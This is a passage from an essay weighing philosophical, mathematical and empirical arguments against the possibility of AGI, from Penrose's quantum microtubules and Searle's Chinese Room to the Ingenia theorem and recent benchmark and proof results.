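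Theorems of this kind apply more securely to the control problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, assume that intelligent behaviour is computable and conclude that such theorems rule out complete guarantees of security. One of them, Rice's theorem, implies that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program would ever take some forbidden action. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular program is safe.

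### Quantum processes in the brain

If mathematicians do something that no program can do, some physical process in their brains must be non-computable. Ordinary quantum computing would not be enough, because a Turing machine can do the same calculations, though slowly. Penrose therefore expects an undiscovered theory of physics to explain the process.

He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff have proposed where in the brain this physics might operate. Their model, orchestrated objective reduction, concerns microtubules, which are hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. In quantum mechanics, an object can be in a superposition, a combination of states that would ordinarily exclude each other, such as being in two places. Penrose suggests that gravity makes superpositions of different arrangements of mass unstable, so that they collapse by themselves after a time of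 roughly

τ ≈ ħ/E

where E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the arrangements and ħ is a constant of quantum physics. The larger the superposed mass, the sooner the collapse. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, give half a second for a billion of the protein units that make up microtubules, spread over about a thousand neurons. In the model, the collapses influence thought and supply the non-computable element.

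The superposition has to survive until then. Contact with the surroundings normally destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence, and the brain is warm and wet. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) calculated how quickly this would happen. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions both inside and outside its membrane. One collision with a water molecule is enough to end an ion's superposition, and with a million ions exposed, the first collision comes almost immediately. For microtubules, he considered an electrical disturbance in two places along the tube at once and calculated the effect of a single nearby ion.

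Hagan and colleagues agreed that superpositions of firing neurons were unlikely, but said their model did not need them. They also objected that Tegmark had analysed the wrong microtubule process. He assumed that the two superposed positions were at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule. In their model, the separation is between positions of atomic nuclei and is about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times smaller. This smaller separation accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates for microtubules.

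| Process | Time in seconds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition of a neuron firing and not firing | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ | Tegmark |
| Superposition in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ | Tegmark |
| Superposition in a microtubule, recalculated | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Hagan and colleagues |
| The same, with microtubules shielded by a gel inside the cell | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | Hagan and colleagues |
| A neuron firing | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | Tegmark |
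| Thought, speech and movement | 10⁻² to 1 | Tegmark |

Only the shielded estimate reaches the timescale of thought. Hagan and colleagues also pointed out that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last less time as the temperature falls, which is the opposite of what physicists observe. The criticism is fair, but their own figures come from a modified version of the formula with the same defect.

Recent work has not settled the matter. The review *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites an estimated decoherence time for microtubules of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, no longer than Tegmark's. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) supports his result for neurons but finds that superpositions in microtubules could outlast his limit if their surroundings fluctuate much more slowly than ordinary water. In simulations reported in *Quantum Information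 Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (2026), structural disorder in microtubules suppressed long-range quantum effects.

Animal experiments also provide some evidence. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, found that rats given a drug that stabilises microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that findings like this favour the Penrose–Hameroff model. These findings do suggest that anaesthetics act partly on microtubules, but microtubules could matter to consciousness through ordinary chemistry. The model also predicts that the anaesthetics most potent in patients dampen quantum effects in microtubules most strongly. According to *Quantum theories of consciousness*,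 only computer modelling has shown such a correlation so far.

Long-lasting quantum states in the brain would not by themselves make AGI impossible. Thinking would also have to depend on them, and their collapse would have to follow a rule that no program could reproduce. No experiment has found a non-computable process in nature. If one were found in the brain, it would rule out AGI on ordinary computers, but not necessarily on machines that used the same process.

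### The Chinese Room

In 1980, John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in stories and questions written in Chinese. The man uses the rulebook to match the symbols by their shapes and passes back other symbols. One story might be about a customer who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, followed by a question about whether the customer ate it. The man's answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea that they are about a hamburger. Searle argued that a computer also has only rules for manipulating symbols by their shape, so it does not understand Chinese either.

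The most common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the stored symbols, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man's head would then contain two sets of beliefs. He would know nothing about the hamburger if asked in English, but the answers in Chinese would show a detailed grasp of the story. The man's ignorance does not settle whether anything understands those answers. Picturing a man shuffling cards may also mislead people about the scale of the work. At one operation per second, he would need about three million years to reproduce one second of a brain's activity,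 even with a very simple model of each neuron.

We can assess the danger from AI without settling this dispute. A machine that lacked understanding might still behave intelligently, and only an inability to behave intelligently would remove the control problem. Searle did not argue that machines have this inability. His thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a person's. If the questions were about how to break into a bank's computers, the answers would be equally useful to a thief whether or not anything in the room understood them. Searle also thought that brains were machines of a kind, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers could understand too.

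Penrose did argue for the second claim. Chalmers quotes the positions that Penrose distinguished. One of them, which is close to Searle's view, is that a computer could simulate everything the brain does, but the simulation would not make it aware. Penrose held instead that a computer could not properly simulate the brain's activity at all, and he predicted that sensitive enough questioning would usually reveal that a computer lacked understanding.

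The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce the same output. Penrose replied that a program with stored answers would need an answer for every way the conversation could go. With 1,000 possible questions at each of twenty turns, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible conversations. This rules out a program that looks up its answers, but not one that computes them.

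In the same reply, Penrose said he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the easy, intelligent-sounding dialogue he had written for a fictional one. Language models now hold conversations of that kind, and AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades. Someone may yet find questions that expose a lack of understanding in these systems, but that lack would make them safe only if it also stopped them from doing anything dangerous.

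## Objections that intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Lucas and Penrose argued that no program could do everything a human mathematician does. More recent critics argue that nobody will ever obtain a program with human abilities, even if one exists. One objection is that engineers cannot get the mathematical models they would need. The other is that finding the program by machine learning, from examples of human behaviour, would take an astronomical amount of time.

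### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith made the first objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in an October 2026 paper. They distinguish logic systems such as pendulum clocks, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems such as the weather, stock markets and living brains.

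Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features the book uses to identify a complex system. The system's parts change over time, they play different roles, and several physical forces act on them at once. A supply of energy stops the system from settling down. Its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and tiny differences in its starting state can have large effects. It is also non-ergodic, a technical property on which the argument of the 2026 paper mostly depends.

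The argument has four steps:

1. A computer runs programs, and a program implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, and it has to deal with other complex systems.
3. People can obtain only partial models of complex systems.
4. So no program will reproduce human intelligence.

In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) liken the best a machine could do to a weather forecast, which reproduces some of what the weather does and misses the rest.

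Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can find the right equations for a brain, or measure the starting state of its roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. Faster computers would not help, because there would still be no adequate model to run on them. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they do not claim that the workings of a brain would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They call AGI mathematically impossible, but they accept that their thesis is compatible with a brain being simulable in principle, so their claim amounts to saying that AGI is permanently impossible in practice.

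### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same averages as looking at all possible cases at once. For example, if we followed one molecule in a sealed bottle of still water for long enough, the share of its time that it spent in the top half would equal the share of all the molecules that are there now.

In symbols, suppose that x is the starting state of a system, T is the rule that moves it on by one step, and f is some quantity we can measure. For an ergodic system,

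(1/n) · [f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows,

for practically every starting state. The left side is the average of f along a single history, and E[f] is its average over all possible states. The equality holds when the system has no separate regions that it can get stuck in.

A bag of trick coins shows how ergodicity can fail. Half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Someone who draws one coin and keeps tossing it will see only heads or only tails, but if many people each draw a coin and toss it once, about half will see heads. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run average for one person differs from the average across people.

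Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the work of the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Spread over two rounds, that is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round. The typical player loses about 5% each time.

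Suppose four players start with £100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two rounds. They end with £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average has risen to £110.25, but three of them have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average in a very large crowd would be about £13,000, while the median player would have about 52 pence and only about one player in seven would be ahead. The growth in the average comes from a few enormous fortunes. Anyone who used that average to predict their own future would probably be ruined.

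### From training data to impossibility

Machine learning also relies on averages. Engineers adjust a network f to reduce its average error on n training examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ is the penalty for the network's answer. What they care about is R(f), the average penalty on the cases the network will meet in use. The first number is a good guide to the second if the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case turns up equally often in both.

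Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible because no sample of human behaviour can ever be adequate for training a model of human intelligence. In their view, people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, so they keep producing cases that were absent from the training distribution. For example, a program trained on ten years of hospital records might predict next week's admissions very well until a new virus arrived. Its low training error would not guarantee accurate predictions after that.

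The argument conflates being non-ergodic with being hard to learn. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its rules never change. A learner that watched a few thousand rounds could estimate the two factors and the odds, then correctly predict that most players would lose nearly everything. The trick coins are even easier to learn, since one toss reveals every later toss. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is much more regular than a real complex system. But then the obstacle to learning is the irregularity of real systems, or the way their rules change, and the definition of non-ergodicity doesn't establish that either is severe enough to stop a machine from reaching human level.

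"No guarantee" also does not imply "impossible". A program that has learned to add will give the right answer for two numbers that nobody has added before, because the same rule applies. How well a machine handles new cases depends on how much of what it learned carries over, and much of the world is stable in this way. People produce new sentences every day, for example, using grammar that changes slowly. When something more basic changes, engineers can retrain the machine, and it can also take in new information while in use.

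How far machines can generalise remains an empirical question. Landgrebe and Smith think benchmark scores greatly exaggerate this ability, but they accept that flawed benchmarks cannot show AGI to be impossible.

### Whether AGI needs a model of the brain

Their book also argues that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, and that this would require a model able to predict the system's behaviour.

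Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that a machine could do what people do without working the way a brain does, just as two programs can sort the same list of names by different methods. People also differ in ability, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. The book asks self-driving cars for the reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers have never met that standard, and Rapaport suggests counting serious accidents instead.

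Simon makes a related point about hurricanes. Nobody can predict to the minute when a particular storm will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Somebody who hoped to live on as a computer program would want a model of their own brain as precise as that to-the-minute forecast. Building AGI is more like modelling hurricanes in general. It requires only a new system with human-level intelligence, which may not have to be as complicated as a human being.

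This distinction also answers an objection that Landgrebe and Smith make to the argument from simulation. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system. That is true, but a human brain is not such a model either, since even a good doctor cannot forecast next year's epidemics.

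Landgrebe and Smith have denied that their argument depends on a perfect copy. They say nobody knows how to model even a parrot looking for food in a strange place, at any level of exactness. The dispute is therefore about the third step of their argument, the claim that humans cannot build adequate models of complex systems.

Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's claim could mean either that mathematicians currently lack methods for modelling complex systems or that no such methods could exist. Their argument depends on the second reading, but Rapaport finds that their evidence, often stated in phrases such as "any known type of mathematical model", supports only the first. They say that the missing mathematics would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance. Rapaport replies that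 people living before Newton and Leibniz could have said the same about calculus. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of impossibility comparable to the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable.

Approximations can also be good enough. The three-body problem in gravity has no usable general exact solution, but, as Simon notes, NASA has still flown missions such as DART, which hit an asteroid with a spacecraft. There might be no good enough approximation for conversation, but somebody has to try to find one, and it is hard to see how the seven features could settle the question in advance.

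In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say they do not think the human mind can create the necessary mathematics, either alone or with the help of optimisation algorithms. The mention of algorithms is important because training produces models that nobody wrote. Engineers choose a language model's design and training data, but they have no equations that predict its output. If building a machine required such equations, language models could not exist. Landgrebe and Smith accept language models as partial models that can produce mostly correct syntax, but their argument contains no reason why partial models must fall short of human ability.

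### How people cope

If the world is too irregular for any machine to learn, it is not obvious how people manage. People deal with hurricanes and stock market crashes using rough and often mistaken models, and computer simulations are among the best of these. Simon argues that if such models are enough for people to cope, a machine could use them to cope too, and if they are not enough, people don't cope either.

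Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. In their view the brain is not a computer, so it need not calculate its responses from a model. People do handle situations they have never met. An English driver who hires a car in Calais usually manages well within an hour, but that driver has had years of preparation on other roads. It is doubtful that anybody copes with a new situation without any preparation.

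The answer also weakens the case against machines. If a physical object can deal with an unpredictable world without an adequate model of it, the lack of such a model does not prevent a machine from doing the same. Landgrebe and Smith would say that engineers still need a model of the machine they want to build, but evolution produced the brain without equations for it.

Perhaps the brain copes because it is a complex system. Simon doubts that this would rule out computers. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, the patterns that form arguably have most of the seven features. So does a neural network during training, when its weights keep changing and it can get stuck in one region of possible settings. Landgrebe and Smith reply to this kind of example that a logic system can mimic some of a complex system's output without becoming one. That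 may not matter for AGI, because definitions of AGI concern output.

In the second edition of the book, Landgrebe and Smith also argue that machines can never acquire practical intelligence, the unconscious kind that guides most of what people do. They say no relevant training data could ever exist. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which held that skilled people rely on know-how they cannot state as rules. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright on a wet corner without being able to write down how. Dreyfus's argument was a good one against its main target, programs whose rules people had written by hand.

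A network that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rules, so Landgrebe and Smith's objection also depends on their claim about data, which seems doubtful. Cameras and motion sensors can record what skilled people do, and a robot that tries to ride a bicycle produces data each time it falls off. Collecting enough data might be slow and expensive, but that would only be a reason to expect a delay.

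### Learning without assumptions

The mathematician David Wolpert proved the basic no-free-lunch theorems, which formalize the worry that past examples guarantee nothing about new ones. As Brcic and Yampolskiy put it, if every possible learning problem is equally likely, all learning methods perform equally well on average.

For example, suppose three switches control a lamp according to an unknown rule. The switches have eight possible settings, and the lamp could be on or off for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees what the lamp does for six of the settings and has to predict the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, one for each combination of on and off in the two remaining settings. If all 256 rules were equally likely at first, these four are equally likely now, so the learner will get one of the two right on average, whatever it predicts. Looking for patterns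 therefore works no better than tossing a coin, and seeing more settings wouldn't help the learner predict the rest.

Now suppose the learner knows that just one switch controls the lamp. There are only six possible rules, because the lamp could follow any of the three switches and be on when that switch is up or when it is down. Three well-chosen observations are enough to identify the right one. The learner succeeds because it began with a true assumption about the wiring.

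Philosophers knew long before computers that the same evidence can fit different rules. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits the rule that all emeralds are green, but it fits equally well the rule that emeralds are green if examined before 2040 and blue otherwise. People choose the first rule without hesitating, although the evidence alone does not favour it. Computer scientists call a learner's preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well an inductive bias. People have many such biases, and Teng, Wenliang and Zhang describe one in *Human learning of probability distributions is biased toward moderate structural complexity* (2026).

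The theorem shows that no method works on every conceivable problem. It doesn't rule out learning, which people and machines do all the time. To derive a limit on AGI from it, someone would have to show that the problems people solve have as little pattern as the behaviour of a lamp whose 256 possible rules are equally likely.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more sophisticated argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so that a program for human-level AI exists, but set out to prove that nobody can find one by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

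Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she has time for, each recording a situation, s, and something a person did in it, b. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, A, that fits within a given amount of memory, K, and behaves roughly as a human would.

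"Roughly" sets a very low standard. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours, and let Bₛ be the ones that a person might show in situation s. If there are sixteen possible behaviours and four would be human-like, a program that picked at random would succeed a quarter of the time. Dr Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better than that:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't have to succeed every time, but its probability of success, δ(n), can't shrink faster than that either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning.

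To show that it is intractable, they connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples consisting of a string x of n binary digits and an answer y, which is 0 or 1. They also promise that one of two things is true:

- Some fast program, no longer than a given length k, always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of that length is right more often than ½ + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

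The task is to say which case holds. The first allows perfection, while the second, with n = 10,000 and c = ½, allows an advantage over guessing of less than one part in 10³⁰. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling even such different cases apart is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would therefore give fast methods for a huge family of problems, including the delivery driver's search for the shortest round. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such methods exist, though nobody has proved it.

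The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, with K set to k.
3. It produces a program. Test this program on fresh examples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat the process many times and keep the program that does best.
5. If a perfect program exists, her method will almost certainly have found one that clearly beats chance. If none exists, no program of that length can clearly beat chance. So the best score reveals which case is true.

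Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. If no fast solution exists, Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" assumes that real engineers face a task at least as hard as that of Dr Ingenia, its hypothetical engineer, because their data is worse than hers. It concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human in casual use but is wrong in exponentially many situations. According to the paper, building the mind one ability at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to make the parts and join them would be a fast way to make the whole. The paper also argues that if a system seems very human-like, people have not tested it critically enough.

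### Which distribution the proof covers

The most important criticism comes from Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. Dr Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the second step of the proof applies it to the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which could come from almost any source. A method that worked perfectly on human behaviour might fail on these examples. The procedure would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if her method can learn from any distribution, and the proof's appendix does assume a method that succeeds "regardless of the distribution".

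The theorem is that, under that assumption, no fast method can learn everything that a fast program could do. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this, more or less, since the 1980s. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles a message into a string of digits by a short, fixed recipe. A computer can apply the recipe in an instant, but nobody expects a learner to work it out from scrambled messages. Someone who answered every question in this way would be impossible to imitate, but people don't talk like that.

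Guerzhoy shows the mistake by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Because the proof uses no facts about people, it would also imply that no machine can learn to label the photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker or lighter than a medium grey, a task that takes one line of code.

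Language models provide a similar test, in which the text so far is the situation and the next word is the behaviour. A program that picked from 50,000 words at random would rarely be right, and language models do far better than that on text they have not seen. Written language is only part of human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language too, and the standard they set is only just above chance.

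This is a common error about hard problems. No known method quickly finds a delivery driver's shortest round for every possible set of addresses. But if all sixty addresses lie along one straight road, the driver can start at one end and work along it. We would have to know something about where the addresses are to show that a particular round is hard to find, just as we would have to know something about human behaviour to show that it is hard to learn. Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions do not make her task easier than the real one, because although van Rooij and colleagues removed errors from her data, they also required her method to handle distributions that no engineer would ever meet.

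Van Rooij and colleagues did put one restriction on the distribution, which is that a reasonably fast program could generate the examples. This restriction, which Van Rooij has stressed, is the nearest thing to an answer to the objection, and it fits their assumption that human thinking is a fast computation. But Guerzhoy replies that it excludes far too little, since fast programs can also generate endless gibberish or scrambled messages. Some of the group have since repeated the theorem's conclusion without addressing the objection. As things stand, the objection seems decisive against the proof, although it doesn't show that human behaviour is easy to learn, nor does Guerzhoy claim that it is.

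The theorem also does not apply directly to AGI, because Dr Ingenia has to imitate people, whereas most definitions of AGI require a machine to perform tasks as well as people do. A chess program that learns by playing against itself uses no human games, yet it can beat the best human players. Where a machine can check its own results, as in chess or formal proof, it can learn from those checks as well as from human examples. Even a correct version of the theorem would not rule out this route to AGI.

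### What a better proof would need

Guerzhoy describes three barriers to repairing the proof. The first is that a repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour, which nobody has. Without one, mathematicians cannot connect that distribution to problems like Perfect-vs-Chance.

A second approach is to look for a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. People can follow the instructions for a cipher, so perhaps human behaviour contains scrambled messages after all. Guerzhoy sees several difficulties. People have small working memories and need pen and paper for long calculations. The method may be easy to learn from examples that include this written work. Without it, the task may be impossible for an uninteresting reason, just as nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret key that the data never reveal. Also, most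 of the complicated procedures people follow already exist as computer code, which a machine could learn from directly.

The last barrier is inductive bias. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to pictures. They detected the same small patterns everywhere in an image, so a network that had learned to recognise an ear in one corner could recognise it in another. This design would not help with scrambled messages, which lack the structure of photographs. A design suited to human behaviour might similarly help to produce AGI. A proof that no such design exists, or that nobody could find one, would have to cover every possible design.

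Engineers might never find the right bias. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* makes this point about simple rules of thumb. If famous competitors usually win, "bet on the famous one" is an excellent rule, but that does not show that a process of adaptation could find it in a reasonable time. Similarly, even if a program with human abilities is possible, engineers might not be able to find it in a reasonable time. This is the part of van Rooij and colleagues' argument that survives.

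However, Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* that if ordinary physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, then producing them was probably not computationally intractable. Otherwise, either the standard belief about hard problems is false or something exponentially unlikely happened. The selection effect that weakens the argument from evolution also weakens this one.

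Children may be better evidence. Within a few years, a child learns to speak and behave like the people nearby from a limited number of examples. This happens in almost every family, so a selection effect can't explain it. The child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, which probably gives it very useful biases that engineers may not know how to reproduce. But children show that a physical system with those biases can learn human behaviour from examples.

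## What existing AI systems show about feasibility

Existing machines are more direct evidence of what machines can do than human brains are. Machines' successes are much more informative than their failures, because a machine that does X disproves the claim that no machine can, however good the argument for that claim looked, while a failure shows only that this machine, with its particular training and tools, did not do X. For example, no chess program had beaten a reigning world champion in a match by 1996, but one did in 1997.

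Failures are still some evidence about feasibility. If many well-funded teams tried very different methods and all got stuck on the same task for decades, that would be reason to suspect that the obstacle was in the task itself. The failure of one year's models is much weaker evidence, particularly when the previous year's models failed at easier tasks.

Successes can mislead too. A machine that repeats an answer from its training data has not solved the problem. And even if one machine can do X and another can do Y, there may be no machine that can do both.

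### Long software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's standard method assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes people t hours follows a curve,

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

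where h is the time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 80% of the tasks that take people 6¾ hours, and 20% of those that take 108 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from a new set of harder tasks whose answers METR can check. On the coding and optimisation tasks in that set, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

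Horizons this long are hard to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR often has to guess how long the longest tasks would take a person. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

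Others have reanalysed METR's data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that this changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

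None of these corrections matters much to whether AGI is possible. If the true horizon were 12 hours instead of 27, AI systems would still be completing jobs that take a skilled programmer more than a working day.

### Unfamiliar games

A long software task may resemble thousands of others in a model's training data. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to avoid this by using small puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The player gets no rules or stated goal, and has to try moves, watch what changes and work out what counts as winning.

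ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 in two setups. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the second, and on 96% of levels it used fewer moves than the median person.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) objects to the higher score, 99.9%. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to rank models, because competitors should get the same help. It has little bearing on feasibility, because a model with a harness is still a machine. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

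Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own shorthand and used them to plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind, called the result vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He also said it was not proof of AGI, because nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks.

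### The case that benchmarks mislead

Landgrebe and Smith, whose argument from non-ergodic systems would rule out AGI, think test scores are poor evidence of general ability. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Companies advertise their benchmark scores, so they have an incentive to raise them by any means that works.

SWE-bench asks a model to fix 2,294 real faults in public software projects. Companies usually reported results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked, and the best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting those results. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests rejected working solutions. OpenAI also found that models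 from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

These two findings bias the scores in opposite directions, since memorizing official solutions raises them and tests that reject working solutions lower them. The 59.4% is also not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because OpenAI's staff picked problems the model had trouble with, where faulty tests would be more common. The audit shows that the last few points on SWE-bench Verified meant very little, but it doesn't show that the models were worse programmers than their scores suggested.

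The evidence of memorisation is more damaging. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was. This is hard to explain unless the questions were in the models' training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects such contamination reliably in all circumstances. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released, using code that was not publicly available, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the difference.

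Using human or AI judges to evaluate models creates further problems. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Even if all the versions were equally good, the luckiest would look better than it was. AI judges are biased towards longer answers, and citations and formatting also influence their scores.

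Landgrebe and Smith then predict that tests with fresh material, kept out of training and constantly renewed, will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) The prediction is useful because some tests already come close to those conditions.

One weakness of ARC-AGI-3 is that ARC Prize has to send the games to a company's servers to test the company's model. ARC Prize's public competitions avoid this by using programs that can run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the December 2026 results, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles of an earlier version, ARC-AGI-2. The top score was 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year before. The winners of the ARC-AGI-3 competition reached 72.56%.

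### Proofs that nobody had found

Open problems in mathematics are a better test, because nobody can memorise a proof that doesn't exist yet.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the event in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). His colleague Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it "the most important computational complexity result of the year", at least for now.

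The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, the permanent adds up every product that takes one number from each row and each column, while the determinant adds half of these products and subtracts the other half. Those minus signs allow a shortcut. A computer can find the determinant of a 30-by-30 table in tens of thousands of steps, although the definition involves about 10³² products. According to the theorem, the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

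A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and generations of mathematicians had tried to prove it. It determines how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

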